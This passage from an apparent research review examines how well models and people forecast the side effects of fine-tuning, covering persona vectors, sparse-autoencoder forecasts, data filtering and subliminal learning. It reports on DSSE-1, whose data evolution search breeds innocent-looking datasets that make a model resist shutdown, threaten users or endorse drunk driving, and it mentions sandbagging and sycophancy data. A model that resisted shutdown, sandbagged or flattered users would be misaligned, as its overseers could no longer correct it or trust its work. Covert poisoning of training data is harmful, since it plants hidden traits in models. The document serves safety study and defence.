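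The outcome is the change in how often the model follows a second value, measured in scenarios where two values conflict. If the model follows that value in a share a of scenarios before training and a′ afterwards, the score is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) for a rise, or (a′ − a) / a for a fall.

A rise from 60% to 80% scores +0.5 because it covers half the distance to 100%, and a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5 because it covers half the distance to 0%. The prediction is the cosine similarity of the two values' vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A higher similarity predicts that training on one value will strengthen the other more.

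To predict how training on one value would affect another, the best methods used the model's activations on example responses. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured changes, while comparing written descriptions of the two values gave only 0.05. Liu and colleagues also embedded the example responses as text with a separate model, which worked better than the descriptions but not as well as the activations. Another of their methods used the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations to estimate the direction in which training would push them.

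Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, which limits how accurate its predictions can be. If it predicts that training on honesty makes a model less kind, it must also predict that training on kindness makes the model less honest. Liu and colleagues estimate that a perfect predictor with this restriction could still reach 0.89 on their data. The restriction might matter more elsewhere. In Hunter and colleagues' SFT runs, the effect of one trait on another correlated only weakly with the reverse effect (0.18).

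Persona vectors also predicted how well a model would keep to the values it was trained on. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values each. They then put a value-violating response in the conversation and checked whether the model went along with it. Models trained on sets with more similar vectors resisted better, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between written descriptions was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

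These predictions are about named values, so a developer with a dataset would first have to work out which value it teaches. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the dataset instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each active on only a small share of text. A feature often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as refusing a request or using bold type.

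Their data consist of preferred and rejected responses for DPO. For a group of related features, they measure how much more often the features are active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, then compare one part of the dataset with the rest:

Δ = (average difference inside that part) − (average difference outside it).

As an invented example, suppose a refusal feature is active in 10% of preferred responses and 50% of rejected responses to requests for dangerous information, but is equally common in both for other requests. Then Δ is −0.4 for the dangerous requests, and the forecast is that DPO will make the model refuse them less often.

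Bhalla and colleagues compared these predictions with the change in feature activity after training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a widely used open dataset. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9). A second version starts from a type of prompt, such as physics questions, and looks for features that the data favor in responses to it. It explained 58%, perhaps because some of these prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data.

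An R² of 0.9 is much better than a correlation of 0.45, but it comes from an easier task. Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, the dataset used for training, while Liu and colleagues predicted effects on values outside the training data. Bhalla and colleagues' forecasts show what the model will learn from the data, which may include things the developer never noticed, but the R² of 0.9 doesn't show how far what it learns will generalize beyond that data.

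Bhalla and colleagues checked some of the forecasts against behavior. The data favored complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model was easier to prompt into giving harmful answers on standard safety tests. The second version pointed to sycophancy about physics, questionable fan fiction and links added to answers on sensitive topics, and all three increased after training. They chose these as some of the most striking cases, so we can't tell from them how often such a forecast is a false alarm.

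Both methods, like the injection method of Wang and colleagues, need access to activations, so outsiders can't use them on proprietary models such as GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the closest substitute they can run is the target's prior rate of bad answers, which alone has an AUROC of 0.410. But the prior rate doesn't depend on the training data, so its poor result is weak evidence of how well an activation-based method would do on their benchmark.

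As with the injection method, these forecasts could capture something specific to the target even though an outsider makes them. But Liu and colleagues found that different models represent the relations between values in much the same way. Persona-vector similarities had an average correlation of 0.84 across the models and training methods they compared. Vectors from one model might therefore predict another model's changes nearly as well as that model's own vectors. Neither study asked the target for its own forecast, so neither shows how much better the activation-based forecasts are than the model's own.

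### Using forecasts to filter data

A forecaster that can tell which datasets are harmful might also help developers remove the harmful examples. Chen and colleagues built a loop to do this. The forecaster estimates the risk of each failure and identifies the patterns in the data that seem responsible. A classifier then reads each example with this information in its prompt and removes those that show the behavior. The loop repeats until the forecast risk of every failure is no higher than it is for harmless data.

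They first tried this on a mixture with known labels. Half of the examples were harmless, a quarter were sycophantic business advice, and a quarter were sandbagging (deliberately poor work) on coding tasks. Without the forecaster's information, the classifier caught 2% of the sandbagging examples. A more neutrally worded prompt raised this to 9%, and the forecaster's information raised it to 21%.

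The more realistic test used 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, that had all passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. The loop removed 244 of them. As a control, Chen and colleagues removed 244 at random instead. They then fine-tuned models on each version and measured how much more often the models picked bad answers to multiple-choice questions. They averaged the increases over 15 failures, counting any decrease as zero. The table gives the results in percentage points.

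| Model | All data | Filtered by forecast | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering by forecast reduced misalignment in all three models, but for GPT-4.1 random removal reduced it more. The ranking was the same when the forecaster made a second selection, so one unlucky selection doesn't explain it. For Qwen3.5-4B, random removal doubled the misalignment, although there is no reason to think it removed a disproportionate share of the good examples. This suggests that effects of a point or two can depend heavily on which examples remain. The reductions for Nemotron and GPT-4.1 are about 0.3 and 0.1 points, too small to matter much in practice.

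The loop did better when there was more bad data to remove. Chen and colleagues replaced 100 of the 1,000 conversations with sycophantic business advice and repeated the test on two models. Filtering by forecast cut the added misalignment by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron, both statistically significant reductions.

The results were less encouraging in open-ended conversations. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic in which one model holds long conversations with another to draw out bad behavior. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how concerning it is. They ran 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1. The average score was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the UltraChat data, and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the data filtered by forecast. The difference between the last two is well within the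 margin of error. In conversations of up to 10 turns, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly worse.

Fine-tuning on the unfiltered data did not clearly make GPT-4.1 worse on this test, so filtering had little harm to prevent. The version with 100 sycophantic examples would have been better to test with Petri, because filtering had a measurable effect on the multiple-choice questions in that version.

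A behavior may be hard to remove even when it has been forecast correctly. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out examples of the questionable fan fiction that their method had identified, but DPO on the remaining data still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They suspect the model had learned the behavior in earlier training, and that related examples in the remaining data were enough to strengthen it.

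## Do models forecast fine-tuning better than human researchers?

Human researchers can be badly wrong about what training data will do. Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, told the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours that his team ran a small survey asking people to predict the experiment's result, and they did not expect it. This is weak evidence of how well researchers predict in general, because it concerns a single experiment that became well known for being surprising.

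Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models matched or beat people at forecasting tasks that rely on judgment, but their own baselines include no human forecasters. Ye and colleagues, from the research organization Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, asked both machine-learning researchers and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to name the side effects of fine-tuning on the same 64 datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was right much more often, but the size of its lead depends on which answers count as right, and the human researchers had less information.

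### Datasets that give little away

Before this work, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, most built by hand. Ye and colleagues automated the search. They chose eight behaviors: recommending self-harm, treating drunk driving as fine, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, talking like someone from the nineteenth century, becoming distressed under criticism, steering people towards academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilization against humanity. For each, they looked for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and responses that would bring out the behavior in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

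One of their methods, data evolution, works like breeding. A language model writes 200 short descriptions of possible datasets, and another model writes out the datasets. The researchers fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B on each dataset and score its description by

fitness = b^0.8 × e^0.2.

Here e is how strongly the trained model shows the behavior, and b is how harmless judge models rate the data, based on whether the data seem natural and whether a reader would foresee the behavior. Both run from 0 to 1. A description with b = 0.95 and e = 0.2 has a fitness of 0.70, while one with b = 0.5 and e = 0.8 has 0.55, so a weak effect from innocent-looking data scores higher than a strong effect from suspicious data. The fittest descriptions survive, and slightly edited copies of good ones replace the rest. Over 40 generations and eight behaviors, the search took about 190,000 fine-tuning runs.

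Another method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite real answers. It rewards each rewrite according to how far one training step on it would push Qwen3-1.7B towards the behavior. Ye and colleagues also adapted two techniques from research on subliminal learning. In the more productive one, a "teacher" model instructed to hold the trait answers everyday questions instead of continuing lists of numbers.

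A long search can exploit quirks of the models used to judge its results, so the researchers re-scored the results with models not used in the search. Claude Opus 4.8 re-marked the trained models' answers. Three versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol, read each dataset and tried to pick its target behavior from the list of eight. A dataset counts as more surprising when more of them pick wrongly. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still raised their target behavior, and these make up the DSSE-1 collection (short for "datasets with surprising side effects"). All three GPT-5.6 models picked wrongly for 20% of the datasets in the collection.

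One of the datasets they all missed consists mostly of casual cooking help, such as how to replace cumin in taco meat. After fine-tuning on it, Qwen3-1.7B told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home, then advised them not to drive for 24 hours. Claude gave this contradictory reply the full score for encouraging drunk driving. The model's average score over all 80 test questions was 0.22, compared with 0.10 before fine-tuning. Many of the effects that forecasters had to predict were about this small, and some did not reappear on retraining.

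### Twenty-one researchers

Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers through research labs and gave each of them nine datasets. One dataset was an attention check, whose examples either openly encouraged drunk driving or came from a nineteenth-century speaker. Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who failed to recognize it. The remaining 21 included 13 PhD students, three people who had finished a doctorate, two master's students and an undergraduate.

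Participants saw ten random examples from each dataset and could open all 150, which they did in about a third of cases. The eight behaviors appeared after at least 45 seconds, and participants then chose one and rated their confidence. The median time per dataset was 2.6 minutes. Excluding attention checks, participants made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning effort set very high, made three predictions about each dataset, 192 in all.

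Under the original scoring plan, an answer was correct only if it named the behavior the search had targeted. The researchers were correct 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57% of the time, while random guessing among the eight options would be correct 12.5% of the time.

### Which answers count as right

After the study, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B twice more on each of the 64 datasets and tested it for all eight behaviors. They counted a dataset as inducing a behavior if the behavior appeared in both runs. By this measure, every dataset induced at least one behavior besides its target. A participant who named one of these other behaviors had predicted a real side effect, but the original scoring marked the answer wrong.

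Ye and colleagues therefore rescored the study, counting any behavior the dataset induces as correct. This raises everyone's score, including a random guesser's, because on average about four of the eight options are now correct.

| | Only the target behavior counts | Any induced behavior counts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Researchers | 21% | 63% |
| Always answering "resisting shutdown" | 12.5% | at least 67% |
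| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |

The researchers beat chance by 8 points under the original scoring and by 13 under the new one. Both margins have 95% confidence intervals about 14 points wide, so the researchers probably did better than guessing, but not by much. GPT-5.6 Sol beat chance by 45 points under the original scoring and by 37 under the new one.

Ye and colleagues don't report a score for always giving the same answer, but it follows from their data. Of the 64 datasets, 43 make the trained model resist being shut down, so someone who answered "resisting shutdown" every time would be right at least 67% of the time under the new scoring. That is slightly better than the researchers did, although the difference could be due to chance. The participants had no results from earlier runs, so they could not have known that this answer was so common. As on Chen and colleagues' benchmark, knowing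 the base rate would have helped about as much as reading the data.

GPT-5.6 Sol named the target in 110 of its 192 predictions. Of the other 82, 64 were "resisting shutdown", and 44 of these (69%) were correct. About the same share of all the datasets induce this behavior, so there is little sign that the model's predictions distinguished the datasets that induce it from those that don't. Without credit for those 44 answers, the model's score falls from 86% to 64%, about the same as the researchers'. This correction is harsh because the researchers keep credit for all 70 of their correct answers that missed the target. Still, much of the model's score under the new rule comes from giving one answer that is often correct.

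A constant answer can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's 57% under the original scoring. Each behavior is the target of exactly eight datasets there, so giving the same answer every time scores no better than chance. The model must have used information in the data that the researchers mostly missed.

However, it may have picked up something other than knowledge of fine-tuning. Some of the datasets come from models, such as the teacher models, that had the target behavior in their instructions. A reader who noticed faint traces of those instructions could name the target behavior without knowing how training works. In the reinforcement-learning method, the model that rewrites the answers is never given the target behavior. Apart from four datasets made another way, this method's datasets were the hardest for all three GPT-5.6 models. That is consistent with the models relying on traces of the instructions,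 though the methods also differ in other ways.

A third scoring method would avoid both problems by measuring how much each of the eight behaviors rose after fine-tuning and checking whether the forecaster named the one that rose most. The GPT-5.6 models were already asked to name the behavior that the dataset would induce most strongly and reliably.

Ye and colleagues suggest that resistance to shutdown may be common because fine-tuning makes Qwen3-1.7B more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it tends to answer with stock disclaimers before fine-tuning. For a later release, DSSE-1.1, they rewrote these questions and counted a dataset as inducing resistance only if its effect was bigger than fine-tuning on random ordinary data usually produces. In a sample of 540 datasets from that release, 71% still induced resistance, so a lax threshold can't be the whole reason.

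### An uneven contest

GPT-5.6 Sol read every dataset in full, while the researchers usually saw only ten of the 150 examples. It got complete definitions of the behaviors, while the researchers got short descriptions. It was also warned that training on data that looks completely ordinary could cause any of the eight side effects, and Ye and colleagues don't mention giving the researchers that warning. The researchers also had little reason to spend long on each dataset, whereas someone deciding whether to train a real product on one would presumably take more than 2.6 minutes.

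The comparison is further complicated because the datasets were chosen partly by how well three GPT-5.6 models had done on them. For each behavior, Ye and colleagues took two datasets that all three models had identified correctly, two that only two models had, two that only one had and two that none had. This fixed the models' average accuracy on the target behavior at 50% before any person took part. Luna identified 44% of the targets, Terra 45% and Sol 61%. The 57% in the table is Sol's accuracy at a higher effort setting, so it partly reflects how many easy and hard datasets the researchers included.

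It is unclear whether this helped GPT-5.6 Sol. The 64 datasets were harder for the three models than a random sample would have been if the models identify more than half of the targets in the full collection, and easier if they identify fewer. The search probably worked against language models. Nearly half of the study's datasets come from data evolution, which selects data that another language model, Gemma 4 31B, judges harmless. Data that mislead one model may mislead other models more than they mislead people. A better test would draw datasets at random from the collection and use a forecaster from a model family that was not used to build or select them.

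Datasets that were hard for the models were also hard for the researchers. The researchers beat chance by 24 points on datasets where all three GPT-5.6 models had named the target, but by only 5 points where none had. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two numbers, contradicting the paper's own figure.) The researchers were more accurate when they were more confident, although they usually described their answers as educated guesses.

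Larger models were not reliably better. Ye and colleagues used price as a stand-in for size because OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of Luna, Terra and Sol. Under the more generous scoring, Luna's forecasts were right for 81% of the datasets, Terra's for 88% and Sol's for 86%. In the full collection, Sol was the most accurate on the datasets written by teacher models, but Terra did best on those from data evolution and Luna on those from reinforcement learning.

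The researchers' 63% comes from datasets that the search selected because their effects are hard to foresee, so it doesn't estimate how well people forecast fine-tuning in general. Obvious cases appeared only as attention checks, which 21 of the 25 participants passed. People might do nearly as well as a model on datasets with a visible flaw.

The test also covers only part of what a developer needs to know. Every forecaster had to choose one behavior from a list of eight, so nobody had to judge whether a dataset would have any side effect at all. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether a particular failure would appear, its accuracy was no better than chance. So a model can be better than people at picking the most likely effect from a list but still be poor at judging whether a training run is safe.

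No model in this study forecast the effects of its own fine-tuning. The trained model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the forecasters were GPT-5.6 models and people, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lead is not evidence for or against privileged access.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Older evidence comes from a related task, predicting the results of AI experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal, such as two methods of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contains at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so that the model could not simply remember the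 answer.

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and assigned five to each of five topics. Most had published on their topic. Together they judged 45 pairs, spending an average of nine minutes on each. The majority vote in each group was right for 48.9% of the pairs overall, no better than chance. Wen and colleagues' system, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 past results and connected to a paper search, was right for 64.4%.

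The margin that Wen and colleagues call large is seven pairs out of 45, with 29 correct for the system and 22 for the researchers. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 78%. If we count only the best researcher on each topic, the human score rises to 60%, two pairs short of the system. That score overstates the researchers' accuracy, because Wen and colleagues used the same pairs to pick the best researchers and to score them.

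The system was 77% accurate on the full test set, which is much firmer evidence that it can do the task, but no people took that test. It was also right on 63.6% of 33 further pairs built from unpublished research projects. Using unpublished projects was a useful check against leaked answers, though the sample was even smaller than the one in the human comparison.

Most of the difference came from training on past results. Without it, GPT-4.1 was right for about 52% of the pairs in the full test set, and other leading models of the time did similarly. Wen and colleagues showed each pair to the model in both orders and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, whereas the human experts had to answer only once. Random guessing would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so the models may have had some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe their results as no better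 than random guessing.

When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning instead of the outcomes alone, its accuracy was 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound, since the model that wrote it was close to guessing. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Inkling, although their reasoning data were also unbalanced.

More recent work suggests that this kind of training doesn't require a very large model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models at a similar task, using results from public leaderboards.

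The experts in Wen and colleagues' study had no comparable training. They had read many papers, but they hadn't practiced on thousands of paired ideas and been told after each pair which idea had won. A fairer comparison would give people that practice or use a model that hadn't had it. Ye and colleagues did the latter, since GPT-5.6 Sol had no results from earlier runs, and the model still did better than the people. But a forecaster could easily be good at predicting which method will score higher on a benchmark without being good at predicting unintended side effects.

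### The missing comparison

As of October 2026, no published study appears to compare human forecasts with a model's forecasts of its own fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested self-forecasts and Ye and colleagues tested human forecasts, but we can't combine their results because the datasets, questions and scoring all differ.

Researchers could fill part of this gap with little extra work by reusing the 168 human predictions. Most of the side effects in DSSE-1 carry over to larger Qwen models, so they could ask Qwen3-14B which of the eight behaviors each of the 64 datasets would induce in it, then fine-tune a copy on each dataset and measure all eight behaviors. They would need to rescore the human predictions against the new results. A second model of similar ability should answer the same questions about Qwen3-14B, to help check whether any lead Qwen3-14B has over the human forecasters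 comes from self-knowledge.

A small difference between people and models would take many more predictions to detect. Suppose both are right about 63% of the time, and we want an 80% chance of noticing a true gap of 5 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. The number of predictions needed from each side is roughly

2 × 0.63 × 0.37 × (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,460.

At 2.6 minutes each, that is about 63 hours of researchers' time. The actual time would be higher, because people judging the same dataset tend to make the same mistakes.

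## How much does the outcome depend on which model is trained?

A model's self-knowledge can improve its forecast only to the extent that models respond differently to the same fine-tuning data.

Suppose we fine-tune three models on three datasets and measure how many percentage points sycophancy rises each time. These numbers are invented:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
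| **Business advice** | 28 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| **Poetry feedback** | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| **Cooking tips** | 7 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| **Average** | 16 | 14 | 12 | 14 |

Sycophancy rises by 14 points on average overall. Business advice adds 9 points, and model A tends to change 2 points more than the average model, so we would expect business advice to raise model A's sycophancy by 14 + 9 + 2 = 25 points. The actual rise is 28 points, and the extra 3 come from the combination of model A with the business advice dataset.

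We can compare these sources of variation by squaring each contribution and adding up the squares over the nine cells. The datasets account for 486 of the total of 564 (86%), the models for 24 (4%) and the combinations for 54 (10%).

An outsider who reads the data well but knows nothing about the models could forecast the dataset averages and miss only the remaining 14%. The outsider could also learn from a model's earlier fine-tuning runs how readily it changes in general. The remaining 10% depends on how a particular model responds to a particular dataset, and this is where self-knowledge would be hardest to replace. A developer who only wants to know which dataset is riskiest wouldn't need to forecast that 10%, because the datasets fall in the same order for all three models.

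### Side effects that most models share

Ye and colleagues found their datasets by fine-tuning one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, so the side effects could have been specific to that model. To check, they fine-tuned five other models on the same datasets: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion. They counted a side effect as transferring if the new model showed the behavior significantly more often than it had before fine-tuning.

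The side effect transferred to all five models for 72% of the datasets. It transferred to the Llama models for more than 90% of datasets and to Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as the original model, for 82%, so being in the same family gave no obvious advantage. The share that transferred to all five ranged from 55% for treating drunk driving as fine to 85% for talking like someone from the nineteenth century.

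This test is fairly lenient because it doesn't account for the drift that harmless training causes. Part of the 72% may reflect changes that almost any fine-tuning would cause. In the invented table, those changes would be part of the overall average of 14, not the effect of any one dataset. The test also ignores the size of a side effect, so a side effect could transfer to all five models and still be much stronger in one of them.

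Side effects that a reader could foresee transferred more often. When all three GPT-5.6 models had picked the right behavior from the data, 84% of the datasets transferred to all five models, compared with 53% when none had. A self-forecaster would therefore have more to add on datasets whose effects outsiders find hardest to predict. But some of the difference in transfer could arise because those datasets have weaker effects, which are more likely to miss the threshold in at least one of five models.

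### Splitting up the variation on a real benchmark

Chen and colleagues did a calculation similar to the one above for 2,336 cases from AlignmentForecastBench, which cover 12 models, 20 datasets and 16 failures. The outcome is 1 if the failure appeared after fine-tuning and 0 if it did not.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which failure | 0.08 |
| Which dataset | 0.33 |
| Which model | 0.19 |
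| Combination of model and dataset, plus noise | 0.40 |

The dataset affects the outcome more than the model does, which is why Chen and colleagues built their forecaster around reading the data. However, they attributed variation in the outcome to the datasets first and then to the models. Because they had fine-tuned only 154 of the 240 possible model-dataset pairs, the reverse order might give somewhat different shares.

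The largest share is the 0.40 left over, which is where self-knowledge could matter. Chen and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound because it includes errors in the labels. Converting the outcomes to yes or no also inflates it. If we remove the combination effects from the invented table, business advice raises sycophancy by 25, 23 and 21 points in the three models, poetry feedback by 16, 14 and 12, and cooking tips by 7, 5 and 3. If we count only a rise of more than 15 points as a change, business advice changes all three models, poetry feedback changes only model A, and cooking tips change none. The combination of model and dataset then accounts for 20% of the variation in the yes-or-no outcomes, even though we removed the combination effects from the point values.

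Still, models sometimes respond very differently to the same data. Training on the same 1,000 UltraChat conversations raised average misalignment by 2.05 points in Qwen3.5-4B but by at most 0.02 points in Qwen3.6-27B. A forecast based only on the conversations would have been wrong for at least one of the two models.

Chen and colleagues' forecaster has little information about how target models differ. Among cases that share a dataset, the base rate of each failure gives an AUROC of 0.824, and adding the target's prior rate of bad answers raises it only to 0.841. Chen and colleagues think the clearest way to improve the forecaster is to give it a better signal about the target model. A self-forecast could in principle provide that signal, but the self-forecasts they collected ranked cases no better than chance.

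### Data that affect one model and not another

The best-known case where the choice of model matters is subliminal learning, in which a preference passes from one model to another through data such as number lists. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model told to love owls wrote number lists, and a "student" model fine-tuned on them often came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues concluded that this requires the teacher and student to share a base model.

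Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize the theory behind this conclusion. In simplified form, it treats the teacher's preference as a small change τ to the weights θ that both models started with. Let J be a table of how much each of the model's outputs on the number lists would change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jτ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJτ, where η is the learning rate, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

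τ · (ηJᵀJτ) = η|Jτ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers, or any of its other outputs, tends to move the student's weights in the direction that produced the teacher's preference for owls. This guarantee no longer holds for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

Later experiments with unrelated models fit the theory. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports tests in which OLMo and Qwen each served as teacher for the other, using teachers that preferred cats, dogs or tigers. None of the six preferences rose by more than 1.3 percentage points in the students, and several fell. For instance, Qwen named dogs 10.1% of the time before it was trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs, and 5.2% afterward.

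*Beyond Owls* (2026) describes the same pattern for a skill. The teacher was a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A second copy of Qwen was trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions. Its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, or by 32.5 points when training changed only the attention weights in both copies. A Nemotron model trained on the teacher's answers reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for one trained on the original Qwen's answers.

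### When a trait does pass between different models

Tang and colleagues found that a student can pick up its teacher's preference without sharing the teacher's base model. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their original training data. They counted a run as a success if the student ended up more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than every control student was. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

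| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the bottom row has far more successes than chance would produce, but its typical effect is tiny compared with that in the top row. A few runs had much larger effects, including a rise of 61.1 points between models that shared neither property. Tang and colleagues caution that their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability to model language.

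A trait passes between models more easily when the training signal contains some trace of it. In phantom transfer, the variant that uses ordinary questions instead of numbers, researchers filter out every answer that seems to mention the teacher's preference, but the preference can still reach models from other families. Feng and colleagues say that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the remaining answers, and follow-up studies attribute the transfer to hints left in those answers. Similarly, in DSSE-1, effects that readers could foresee were more likely to be shared.

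Tang and colleagues found something similar with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in a separate comparison, models did not consistently learn better from a copy of themselves. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. When the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed the animal names, almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one, though some remained between copies of the same model.

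### Where self-knowledge could matter most

The two best outside methods both do badly on number lists, because most of the useful information is in the target model's own weights. A reader finds nothing useful in the numbers, and a trial run on an unrelated model usually shows little or no effect.

One proposed explanation, which Feng and colleagues trace to a 2025 paper by Zur and others, is that a model's tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some apparently unrelated tokens. A teacher model that favors owls would therefore write certain numbers more often. If those numbers differ from one model to another, a model that could access its own associations would have information that no one could get from the dataset.

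Researchers could test this with cross-prediction. Copies of Qwen and Llama, each told to love one of ten animals, would write lists of numbers. The original Qwen and Llama would both forecast which animal Qwen would prefer after being fine-tuned on each of Qwen's lists, and which animal Llama would prefer after being fine-tuned on each of Llama's lists. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

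A model might well fail this test, since it may be unable to report an association that is in its weights. An outsider with access to the weights may not need the model's help. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports a way to predict which traits a student will pick up: add a vector for the teacher's trait to the untrained student's activations and check whether the trait appears. Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia, this method added little to what they could predict from the strength of the teacher's preference.

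Some of what looks like a special match between a model and its training data may also reflect general tendencies of either one. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from 13 stages of one model's original training and gave each stage a teacher score and a student score. Multiplying the teacher's score by the student's, with a correction for how close the two stages were, explained 90–97% of the variation in held-out pairs. If that also holds between separate models, an outsider could estimate how receptive a model is from a few earlier runs, without asking the model to predict it.

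### Training the same model twice

Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could not forecast perfectly, because fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can give different results. Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B on 540 datasets from DSSE-1.1 that had each raised their target behavior in that model the first time. Only 66% again passed the collection's strict test, which requires a larger effect than ordinary data usually produces, while 75% passed a looser test that only compares the behavior with its rate before fine-tuning.

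The sizes of the effects were much more stable. Scores from the first and second runs had a correlation of 0.96, and the datasets that failed the second time mostly had weak effects in the first run. This noise would therefore affect a forecast of the size of the change less than a yes-or-no forecast. The failure rate is probably higher than it would be for datasets picked at random, because Ye and colleagues chose these datasets for passing the first time, and some must have passed by luck.

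If an effect appears in a share q of repeated runs, the best forecast is q, and its average Brier score is q(1 − q). If each of the 540 datasets had a 66% chance of passing again, no forecaster could expect to score below 0.66 × 0.34 ≈ 0.22. The real limit is lower, because datasets with strong effects pass nearly every time and a good forecaster could identify some of them.

Some apparent failures to transfer may be ordinary variation between runs. After retraining, 75% of DSSE-1.1 datasets passed the looser test again in the model they were found on, which is lower than the 82% of DSSE-1 datasets that transferred to Qwen3-14B. The two collections use different judges and selection rules, so this doesn't show that the effects are more reliable in other models.

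The same problem affects the 0.40 left over in Chen and colleagues' analysis. They simulated drawing new answers from the same fine-tuned models and found that only 2.2% of the labels would change, but the simulation leaves out variation from repeating the fine-tuning. To measure that, they would have to fine-tune some of the models on the same dataset several times. Self-knowledge could help explain differences between models only if they are larger than the differences between those repeats.

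## Can models forecast a run from its objective or settings instead of its data?

In nearly all the fine-tuning runs discussed so far, including those in the SFT-only AlignmentForecastBench, the responses the model learned from were written before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model generates these responses during training, so a forecaster who knows the reward must also predict which responses the model will try.

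### What the model tries

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best possible result then has a simple form, which Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use as a starting point:

p*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Here p is the original probability of response y to prompt x, r is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of its replies, a flattering reply gets a reward of 1, any other reply gets 0, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the weight of flattery by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises flattery to 45% of replies. If flattery had started at 0.1% of replies, the same reward would raise it only to about 0.7%.

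Actual training can fall short of this, because the model learns only from the responses it happens to produce. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt is weighted by its reward minus the group's average. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, these weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied the consequences in small models trained from scratch on text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. Models learned to switch to the hammer in nine of ten runs with small groups when the original training data showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, but in none of 90 runs when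 the data showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer. Training even made the switch rarer, because using the key kept earning rewards.

The researchers could predict which runs would succeed by counting the groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. If each attempt does so with probability p, a group of N attempts contains a success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

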